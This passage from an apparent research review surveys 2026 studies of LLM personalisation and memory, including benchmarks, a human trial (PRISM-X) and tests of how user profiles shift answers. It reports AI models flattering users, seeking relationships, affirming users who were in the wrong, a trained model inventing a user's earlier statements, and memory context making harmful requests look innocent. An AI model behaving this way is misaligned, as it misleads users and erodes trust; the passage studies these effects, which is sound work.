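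Jiang and colleagues also trained a small model with 4 billion weights to write profile summaries. It read each history in eight chunks and kept a summary of at most 2,048 tokens. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. The reward depended on whether the final summary led to a suitable answer. One summary recorded that the user liked riverside walks in spring but avoided grassy areas because of a mild pollen allergy. Using its summaries, the model answered 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for a similar model that read the whole history and 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Unlike GPT-5-Chat, the small models had been trained on 18,000 questions from the same source, which gave them an advantage. The more informative result is that replacing the history with a summary one-sixteenth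 as long did not measurably reduce accuracy on this test.

### How newer models do

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on models from the second half of 2026. It tested 54 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on data from 42 real people. Each person logged meals, work, exercise, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The models had to predict those answers.

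With the full log, the best model got 55.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Adding the person's self-description and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers raised the best score to 73.2%. A real service would have no such summary, so 55% is closer to what users could expect. Even that may be too high, because about half of the events in each log are synthetic and were written partly to contain clues to the survey answers. Removing those clues lowered scores by 3 to 6 points when the models also had the self-description and summary.

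The tasks differ too much from those in PersonaMem-v2 to show how far models have improved in a year. Results also depend heavily on what a model has to infer. *MyPCBench* (2026) includes 11 tasks that require an agent to work out an unstated habit from many records, such as how much the user usually tips. Anthropic's Claude Opus solved nine of them perfectly (82%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five (45%). An agent can calculate a tipping habit once it has found the records, but it may not be able to infer a taste in holidays from any number of them.

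### Longer histories and vaguer hints

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, varied the history and the wording of the hints separately. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users with 1,300 preferences and expresses the same preference in four ways. For someone who prefers guesthouses to chain hotels, the four ways might look like this:

| Expression | Example |
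|---|---|
| Direct statement | "I prefer guesthouses to chain hotels." |
| Mention in context | The same preference comes up partway through a chat about a trip |
| Stylistic hint | "Yet another lobby that could be in any city on earth." |
| Experience over time | The user books a chain hotel in one chat and, weeks later, raves about a guesthouse in another |

The models then answered an open question, such as where to stay in Barcelona, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best with direct statements, worse with mentions in context, and worst with the two implicit kinds, which did not differ significantly from each other. The hints were clear to human testers, who saw only the relevant conversation and picked the right answer in 98% of cases with stylistic hints and 96% with experience over time.

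For the GPT-5 models, ratings also fell significantly each time the history grew, from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, then 72,000, then 142,000. They fell again when the history stayed at 142,000 tokens but more of the unrelated chat came after the hints, so the hints' distance from the question matters as well as the history's length. Several other models showed little or no decline. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models rarely used the preferences in open answers in the first place, so their ratings had little room to fall.

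Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference between histories of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. One possible reason for the disagreement with RealPref is the filler text. PersonaMem-v2 pads its histories with coding and mathematics, which are easy to tell apart from personal chats, while RealPref uses small talk and everyday questions.

A one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences fixed some of the failures. In histories of 142,000 tokens, it helped the GPT-5 models about as much as retrieval did. The models could evidently find many of the preferences but did not apply them unprompted. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval worked best.

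Guo and colleagues also compared retrieval with Mem0, software that extracts and stores short memories. They tested both with Qwen3-235B, an open model, and rated how clearly its answers took account of the user's preference. When users stated the preference directly, the two methods scored about the same (4.45 for retrieval and 4.48 for Mem0). When users revealed it through experiences spread over several chats, Mem0 scored 4.29 and retrieval 3.70, probably because a search could not find the preference in any single message. The comparison was small and used a basic retriever. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) argues that simple retrieval is stronger than researchers had thought.

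RealPref also showed that the options in a multiple-choice test can reveal the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56% of the questions correctly without seeing any history, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If a user dislikes chain hotels, for example, three options may be chain hotels, so the fourth stands out. On true-or-false versions of the same questions, the model got 55% right without the history, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

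### Asking a few questions instead

A new user has no history to search or summarise, which is known as a cold start. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method that asks a new user a few questions and infers their other preferences from which preferences tend to occur together in other people.

The version with user types is the easiest to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all users are casual and half formal, and that 5% of casual users and 60% of formal ones reject a conversational tone. A new user rejects it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user is formal rises from 50% to

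0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.92

If 80% of formal users and 10% of casual ones want formal definitions, the probability that this user wants them rises from 45% to about 75%, although CAPE has not asked about definitions. In general, the update after reply vₜ to question aₜ is

P(z | Hₜ, x) ∝ P(vₜ | aₜ, z, x) P(z | Hₜ₋₁, x)

where z is the hidden description of the user, x is the task and Hₜ is the record of questions and replies so far. CAPE can then choose the question whose reply should reduce its uncertainty about z the most. After five questions it predicts the user's whole profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' objection, that the reply may have no bearing on the task, applies here too.

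Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, common-sense and social questions. On average, each simulated user cared about only two to four of the 15 answer features that CAPE could ask about. A score of 0 means an answer is as good as a generic one, and 100 means it is as good as one written with the user's full true profile. The figures below are averages over the four subjects.

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
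|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask informative questions | 5 | 25.3 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |

CAPE, which uses a statistical model with about 12,000 parameters, scored 12 points higher than an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with reinforcement learning. The language model tended to settle on a fixed list of questions, and in mathematics it asked every user the same ones. To match CAPE's results, it needed 2.5 times as many questions in mathematics and 7 times as many in medicine. On common-sense and social tasks, it did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one.

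These ratios overstate how much the questions helped. Using other people's average preferences without asking any questions also beat reinforcement learning, and CAPE's five questions added only about 5 points to that score. Choosing the questions carefully contributed little of the improvement, since five chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. Most of it came from the learned correlations between preferences. Without them, scores stayed near the population average however many questions the system asked. The correlations come from simulated users, so they may partly reflect which tastes a language model tends to group together. If real people's preferences are less correlated, each answer will reveal less about their other preferences.

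### What a planted preference can test

Planting a preference lets researchers change one thing at a time. Guo and colleagues could lengthen a history while keeping the user, preference and question the same, so they could attribute the lower ratings to length. In real chat records, the long histories would come from different people than the short ones. Planting also lets researchers tell whether a model missed a preference or found it and failed to apply it.

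Simulated users' preferences are easier to infer than those of real people. GPT-5 wrote the conversations in PersonaMem-v2, checked their quality and helped to grade the open answers, so a preference that GPT-5 could not recognise was unlikely to enter the test. Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues tried a more talkative one, the model trained by reinforcement learning learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. Zhang and colleagues cite growing evidence that synthetic behaviour differs from that of real people, so they recruited human participants.

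The benchmarks also differ on what counts as a good answer. RealPref gives its top rating for preference awareness to an answer "consistently centered on the preference". *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats some such answers as failures. It bases its invented profiles on social-media activity pooled from real users. It marks a system down for announcing "I know you like X", for repeating an interest too often, or for bringing up a past interest in cosmetic surgery when the user wants a hotel. Adding memory software increased this over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others.

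Both scoring schemes rest on the assumption that the profile determines what the user wants. A simulated user with hay fever always prefers the river to the meadow, but a real person with hay fever may have taken an antihistamine and want to see the wild flowers.

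## Experiments in which people judge personalised answers

Only the person asking can say which answer they prefer, but researchers seldom ask them. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) looked at 31 papers on personalisation from a major language-technology conference in 2025 and found only two that ran studies with real end users. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of this kind, in which 530 people compared models adapted to them with models that were not.

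### A blind test of four models

In 2023, 1,500 people contributed to PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations on which Chen and colleagues later tested their adapters. Two years later, 530 of them came back and each talked to four models without knowing which was which. They were born in 52 countries, although almost half by then lived in the United Kingdom or the United States.

The generic model was a version of the small Llama 3.1 8B. Kirk and colleagues trained a second model from it on everybody's PRISM ratings (pooled tuning), and a third on the same ratings labelled by who gave each one (individual tuning). The fourth had no extra training, but its system prompt described the user. For some participants, the description gave only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. For others, it also included the instructions they had once written for an ideal assistant and a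 summary, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, of their past chats and ratings.

Participants went through four rounds, each on a different subject: any topic they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw four models' answers side by side and picked their favourite. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

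### How individual tuning represents a user

Preference tuning usually works on pairs of answers, one that a person preferred and one that the person rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The method for individual tuning, called P-DPO (personalised direct preference optimisation), does this for a particular user. If user u preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x, training tries to make this quantity small:

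−α log σ(Δᵤ) − (1 − α) log σ(Δ₀), where Δᵤ = β log (π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log (π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x))

Here π₀ is an answer's probability under the generic model and π is its probability under the model in training. Δᵤ measures how much training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The function σ converts Δᵤ to a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 before training. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.5, so if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, Δᵤ is 0.69 and σ rises to 0.67.

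Δ₀ is the same margin for an anonymous user. When α is 0.5, the model learns equally from this user's preferences and from people's general preferences, and it can use the general preferences for someone who has given it no ratings.

In the formula, ten learned tokens represent the user. These are lists of numbers that the software places in front of the prompt. Each user's ten tokens are a mixture of ten sets that all users share, so only the ten mixing weights are specific to the user. Learning so few numbers per user suits the data, because PRISM participants gave about 46 ratings each on average. Pooled tuning uses the same ratings without the tokens, so the difference between the two tuned models shows how much it helps to know who gave each rating.

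### A small gain from knowing the individual

| Model | First choice | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | 306 characters |
| User context in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

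Pooled tuning alone produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Individual tuning added about 1.5 points out of 100, which was statistically significant, but the difference in how often people chose each tuned model first narrowly missed significance. The final rankings imply that someone comparing only the two tuned models would prefer the individually tuned one 51% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues offer two explanations. People's preferences may overlap more than expected in such a varied group. Pooled tuning may also personalise a little by accident, because different people ask about different things and the model can learn which kind of answer suits each kind of question. Outdated data is a less likely cause, because 92% of participants agreed that the instructions they had written in 2023 still represented their preferences, although this does not prove that their old ratings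 did.

Answer length explains much of the rest. The odds that a participant chose an opening answer rose by 57% for every extra 100 characters. The next table gives each model's odds of being the first choice relative to the generic model's, where 1 means no difference.

| Model | Odds | Odds after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Pooled tuning | 1.31 | 1.02 |
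| User context in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.98 |

At equal length, the prompted model did about as well as the generic one, and pooled tuning lost its advantage. Individual tuning kept a small advantage, which is the best evidence in the experiment that the ten tokens captured something personal. The rankings at the end of each round are weaker evidence for this, since adjusting them for length left both tuned models at 1.19. But that adjustment may remove too much, because people write more to a model they like, so a long conversation can be a result of their preference as well as a cause. In the ratings, the prompted model's deficit shrank from 3.6 points to 2.0.

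It is unclear why describing the user made answers shorter. The only example summary that Kirk and colleagues print describes a user who likes concise answers, so some of the descriptions may have encouraged brevity.

The preference for length may also be specific to this experiment, because all four models had instructions to keep to about 50 words. In an answer that short, another sentence often adds something useful. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 test cases compiled from chats that users of a Chinese assistant had marked as unsatisfactory. The answers in those chats were much longer, and wordiness was one of the three most common faults.

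The poor result for prompting comes from small, older models with unoptimised prompts, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. Size alone did not help, since participants given a prompted model with 70 billion parameters chose it less often than others chose the version with 8 billion. Current assistants may use such prompts far better.

### What the ratings rewarded

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits to find out how tuning had changed the models. The tuned models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences) and 0.46 higher for specificity (concrete and tailored content).

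Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of any of these traits. Among conversations of equal length, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by each trait's increase in the tuned models gives a rough estimate of how much each trait raised their ratings: about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. On this estimate, which treats correlations as causes, nearly half of the gain came from sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which may not serve the user well.

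Training on people's approval made the model sycophantic here, with or without the individual tokens, though stored memories can also make a model sycophantic. The conversations then reinforced the sycophancy. When a user's message scored one point higher for sycophancy, the tuned model's reply scored 0.15 points higher on average, and flattering replies in turn made users slightly more flattering.

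These ratings measure only immediate approval, which Talebirad and colleagues distinguish from a user's later judgement. The whole session averaged 52 minutes, too short to reveal any harm from a flattering assistant. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a longer, five-day trial of personalised advice.

### Which methods people find acceptable

After the last round, participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate six ways of personalising a model on usefulness, comfort, and how much control each would leave them.

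| Source of information | Useful | In control | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| Full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Demographic details | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Psychological traits, such as mood or mental health | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, seen by camera | 41 | 34 | 32 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the user supplies the information on purpose, and the other four passive. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. Low scores for psychological traits and cameras account for much of that gap. Chat history, which memory features use, averaged about 64. People considered it almost as useful as their own ratings but felt much less in control of it.

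The sample may favour active methods, because everyone in it had volunteered for two studies that involved rating answers and had just spent most of an hour rating them.

### How well simulated users predict real ones

The same experiment also tested simulated users like those in most benchmarks. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details, written instructions and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's four conversations, and in the other it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

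Averaged across everyone, the simulated rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.99 and 0.98, but this is a lenient test because there were only four models to rank. The version of the simulation that read the human conversations also ranked pooled tuning above individual tuning, which reversed the human order in the only comparison that concerns individual taste.

Predictions for individual participants were much worse. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time from the real conversations and 32% of the time from its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants were not perfectly consistent either, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 69% of rounds, far above either simulation.

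GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the order in which the models were presented. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 45% of rounds and the last model best in 7%. People ranked the model in each screen position best in 23% to 29% of rounds. The simulated users also wrote long, polished messages, agreed with the models far more than people did, and rarely raised subjects such as abortion or immigration.

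A benchmark with such simulated users could therefore show that one system is better on average but give little evidence about whether it suits particular people. GPT-4o with a short profile is a simple simulator by current standards, and researchers have since trained models specifically to imitate users.

### Three places where personalisation can fail

The prompted model in PRISM-X might have had a wrong description of the user, a correct one that was irrelevant to the question, or a relevant one that it used badly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) separately test how well models extract user attributes from past conversations, how well they choose the attributes that matter for a new prompt, and whether using those attributes improves the answer.

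The first step used 47 users from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 30 invented users from three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, listed each user's lasting attributes. Three paid annotators read the evidence and judged whether each of the 1,983 attributes made sense. They questioned or rejected an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real, so benchmarks with invented conversations make listing attributes look easier than it is.

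GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 attributes that annotators had marked as uncertain or wrong.

| Problem | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | The model turned one narrow event into a lasting trait |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The conversation shown did not support the claim |
| Confusion of task and user | 16.1% | The model took the content of a task for a fact about the person |
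| No meaning outside the task | 6.0% | The attribute described only the work in hand |
| Other | 3.7% | – |

The errors included inferring from one translation request that the user "is learning French", and from a fictional cover letter that its author had five years of marketing experience. If a memory system stored such errors, a person who once translated a menu might keep getting suggestions for French courses.

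Zhang and colleagues fixed much of this by training a classifier to flag bad attributes and having the extracting model revise them. The classifier was RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on the annotators' judgements. It caught 93% of the bad attributes, although about four in ten of the attributes it flagged were fine. Revising flagged attributes raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90% in a trial with 250 attributes. False alarms do little harm here because the extracting model can keep a flagged attribute or soften its wording.

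### Too many attributes count as relevant

In the second step, people and models judged 3,969 pairs of a prompt and one attribute of a WildChat user, deciding whether the attribute should affect the answer in any way. Each annotator said yes to about 20% of the pairs, while the five models said yes to between 40% and 60%. People may consider an even smaller share relevant in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues had first removed combinations of user and prompt that seemed to have fewer than two relevant attributes.

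The models agreed with one another more than the people did. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, pairs of models averaged 0.60, pairs of people 0.43, and a model paired with a person 0.30. Consulting several models would therefore mostly repeat the same mistake. Over 60% of the attributes the models chose were ones most annotators had considered irrelevant.

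In one example, a user whose profile says "creative" asks how a mode differs from a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, marked the attribute as relevant because a creative person might enjoy more examples. Such reasoning can connect almost any fact about a person to almost any question.

Retrieval by similarity agreed with the annotators less than any of the five models did, whether it matched attributes to prompts by shared words or by meaning.

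Rewriting the instructions helped little here, but training helped more. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the annotators' majority verdict. The share of its chosen attributes that people also considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%, but the share of relevant attributes it found fell from 94% to 67%. Whether the result is better overall depends on the attributes, since leaving out an allergy does more harm than mentioning a hobby unnecessarily.

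### Correct facts do not guarantee a better answer

In the third step, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. Each model wrote one answer with these attributes and one without. The annotators then rated their preference in light of each attribute, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). They judged 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones.

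That figure includes ties, so it does not mean that personalisation usually made answers worse. The average rating was 3.18, slightly better than neutral. Adding the attributes slightly improved answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly worsened those from two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

Language models gave the same personalised answers higher ratings, averaging between 3.41 and 4.02. Several open models rated answers higher when they mentioned a user attribute outright, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", whereas people showed no preference. The models that mentioned attributes most often in their own answers also favoured such mentions most when judging, although this pattern is only suggestive because it rests on five models. A system trained on ratings from such a judge would learn to display what it has stored about the user.

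Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this last problem by training models to predict the human ratings, but the predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the actual ratings, no better than those of the strongest untrained judges.

The three annotators were strangers to the users and had to imagine what a person with a given attribute would want. They agreed only moderately with one another, and they may have dismissed facts that the real user would have wanted the model to consider. Relying on strangers weakens the judgements of whole answers most and the evidence on extraction least, since a stranger can see that one request for a translation does not prove that somebody is learning French. WildChat also identifies people only by internet address, so one "user" may be a whole household.

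In PRISM-X, participants judged models adapted to them, and comparing the two tuned models separates the value of a person's own data from the value of human ratings in general. The study also shows how much answer length can contribute to an apparent failure of personalisation. Zhang and colleagues can identify whether a fact about the user was false, irrelevant or unhelpful, but they do not adjust their comparison of answers for length. Together, the studies make it unlikely that better memory alone would solve the problem, because answers often failed to improve even when they used correct facts that people had chosen.

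### Newer models and the users' own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) combines features of both designs. Its 87 participants judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Each person built an editable profile from their ChatGPT history and added recent events from their life. For each question, software retrieved nine entries from the profile, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer using those entries and one without them.

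The researchers also varied the instructions. The conservative version allowed the model to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary version allowed it to use them when they were relevant and appropriate, and the aggressive version allowed it to use them whenever possible. The figures for each model come from the ordinary version.

| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No difference |
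|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

Two of the three models did better with memory, by 9 and 12 percentage points. With only 821 usable judgements across all conditions, differences of that size could be due to chance. Gemini did 29 points worse with memory, which is harder to attribute to chance. The breakdown by model is also approximate at best, because no weighting of the three models' figures reproduces the overall result for ordinary instructions.

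The researchers had a model select, from up to 100 questions per person, the 15 where memory changed the answer most, so the results do not represent everyday questions. For many of the other questions, the answers with and without memory may have been nearly the same. The results show what happens when memory visibly changes an answer, which can make it better or worse. The trend across the three instructions suggests that pushing a model to use more of the memory does not help.

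Automatic judges again overvalued personalisation. Where participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 as a judge chose it 67% of the time and a widely used scoring model 81%. A simple statistical model trained on the participants' choices predicted them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 55% for always picking the answer without memory. Its two strongest cues were headings and length, as one might expect after PRISM-X, followed by the relevance of the memories. Its accuracy may be close to the highest possible, because when ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they made the same choice in only 74% of the cases where their first preference had been strong.

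Smaller studies have found larger benefits. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each chose the better answer in each of 15 pairs, and the system used these choices to tailor its later answers. The volunteers preferred the tailored answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. A few minutes of explicit choices therefore produced a better result than memory did with the newer models. But the volunteers compared tailored answers only with standard ones, so some of the gain may have come from changes that almost anyone would like, as pooled tuning showed in PRISM-X.

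Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant that reads papers a researcher selects, drafts a profile from them and proposes ways to tailor a report. To give users more control, it lets the researcher edit the profile and proposals before it writes the report. In a first test, all five participants preferred the personalised report to a standard one. In longer interviews, 21 other participants found 73% of the profiles, proposals and reports satisfactory.

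The interviews also revealed nine kinds of error that automatic judges had missed. One was again overgeneralisation, where the profile applied something from one paper to all of a researcher's work. When Balepur and colleagues asked language models to predict which outputs people would find satisfactory, none did better than always guessing the most common verdict. All five people in the first test preferred the personalised report, but they liked the personalised proposals about as often as the generic ones, roughly 60% of the time.

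## Tests of how personal context changes a model's answers

Researchers test the effect of personal context by asking a model the same question with and without a user's profile or history. The question and the model's weights stay the same, so any consistent difference between the answers comes from the added text. Much of this research tests whether personal context makes models more sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Training on people's ratings made the models in PRISM-X more sycophantic.

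A difference between two answers does not show which is better. Someone who mentions a nut allergy should get a different recipe, but someone who mentions being a nurse should get the same answer to an arithmetic question. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what the context should change, and their choice of questions strongly affects the results.

### Agreement and shared viewpoints

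Jain, Park and colleagues used context from real people in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked their ordinary questions to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student sent 90 queries on average, producing a history of about 34,000 tokens.

The study separates two forms of sycophancy, either of which can appear in an answer without the other. Agreement sycophancy is affirming the user excessively, such as telling people they did nothing wrong when they did. Perspective sycophancy is excessively mirroring the user's viewpoint, such as explaining tax policy to a conservative from a conservative angle.

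To test agreement, Jain and colleagues took ten conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite the conflicts as situations any student might describe, each ending with a version of "Was I wrong?". They then used GPT-4o to label the answers, counting one as sycophantic only if it suggested no fault at all. These labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

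Each model answered without context, with a student's full history, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
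| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the student in roughly 75% of its answers instead of 30%. The profile contained less information than the full history but had a much larger effect on three of the models. This is probably partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues think this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user.

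Sycophancy also rose when the researchers replaced a student's history with unrelated chats of the same length, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, so some of the effect had nothing to do with the students. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories and the researchers left those out.

A model needs more information to mirror a user's viewpoint than to agree with the user. When a user asks "Was I wrong?", the question suggests which answer they would like, so the model can please them without knowing anything else about them. A request to explain an immigration policy does not reveal which policy the user favours. The model has to find evidence of the user's politics in their history, and a history of statistics homework and recipes may contain none. If the model guesses wrongly, its answer may move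 away from the user's views.

The results fit this explanation. The students rated explanations of ten American political topics from 1 to 4 for how closely they reflected their own views. On average, adding a student's history made no significant difference for either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini. The students also judged how accurately each model had guessed their politics. Explanations that used the history scored a quarter to half a point higher when the guess was very accurate than when the model could not guess at all. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%.

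### Memories that keep the mistake and lose the correction

Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because companies do not give developers access to their chatbots' memory features. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems that developers can add to a model: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. In each synthetic conversation, one model played a user with a plausible misconception and another played the assistant. The model under test then got a multiple-choice question for which the misconception pointed to a particular wrong answer. The test used 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral choices where most people agree.

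The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to the user's mistaken answer, counting only questions it answers correctly without context. The table gives the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full earlier chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
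| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

A user's stored beliefs may sway a model's answers more on moral questions because the model can treat a moral belief as a value to respect, whereas a belief about chemistry is right or wrong.

The full chat contains both the user's mistake and the assistant's reply, but Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to one or two short memories, totalling 47 tokens, that mostly recorded what the user believed. Bensal and colleagues confirmed this by varying the conversation. When the assistant criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user also accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Mem0 evidently recorded the user's change of mind but not the assistant's objection.

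The wording around the memories also affects the results. When the researchers gave the model the full chat under the prompt normally used for memories, the rate on moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% for the same chat under a minimal prompt. As in Jain and colleagues' study, telling a model that it has information about the user seems to make it more agreeable.

Memories of the user's correct beliefs led the model to correct 38–43% of the science answers and 72–87% of the moral answers that it had got wrong without context. The moral figure is imprecise because GPT-5.2 gets only about ten of the 200 moral questions wrong. A stored belief appears to pull the answer towards what the user thinks, whether or not the user is right.

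### Needless references and narrower advice

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for other side effects. Its benchmark, PRISK, gives 13 models a profile with ten attributes (such as age, profession, health and preferences), memories retrieved from invented chats, both, or neither. Its three scores range from 0 to 100, and a lower score means the context changed the answer more.

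To score irrelevant personalisation, the researchers use questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking, and another model rates how free each answer is from needless references to the user. To score preference narrowing, they use open requests for advice. They pool the options a model suggests to many different users, mark which would be useful to a given user, and measure what share of the useful options the answer includes. For sycophancy, another model rates how far the answer has moved from a general one towards the user's preferences.

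Averaging the 13 models' scores gives the following results.

| Score | No context | Memories only | Profile only | Both | Drop with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from irrelevant references | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Share of useful options included | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 | 61.7 |

Wang and colleagues report the drops as 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, but these figures are points on the 100-point scales. They do not mean that 45.9% of answers contained irrelevant references or that 61.7% were sycophantic. The judging model rated sycophancy from 1 to 5, so the 61.7-point drop in sycophancy is about two and a half steps on that scale.

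The first score starts at 100 largely by design, because a model without a profile has nothing to refer to. Most needless references also didn't harm accuracy. In the three models tested on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%. Models differed widely in how often they made needless references. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

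The profile caused most of the damage, possibly because it accompanied every question, whereas the software retrieved memories only when a question seemed to need them.

It is harder to say whether narrower advice is worse, because the score counts every useful option equally. An answer that explains the three best options in detail scores lower than one that lists ten. The pattern of omissions is more troubling, because Wang and colleagues found that the useful options a model left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health in ways that reinforced stereotypes.

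The large drop in the sycophancy score is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding about viewpoints. PRISK's profiles state the user's preferences outright, so the models do not have to infer them. When Wang and colleagues reversed a stated preference, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. Stating preferences outright may also be why GPT-5.4's score fell from 76 to 21 with both kinds of context, although the slightly older GPT 5.1 did not become more agreeable when given the students' histories.

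Personal context can also make a dangerous request look innocent. *PS-Bench*, the benchmark in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), adds to the model's memory harmless chats about a lasting theme in the user's life, then tests the model with a harmful question. A request about poisons, for instance, might look like a question about pest control if the memory contains many chats about gardening. Standard safety tests miss this problem because they present each request without any history.

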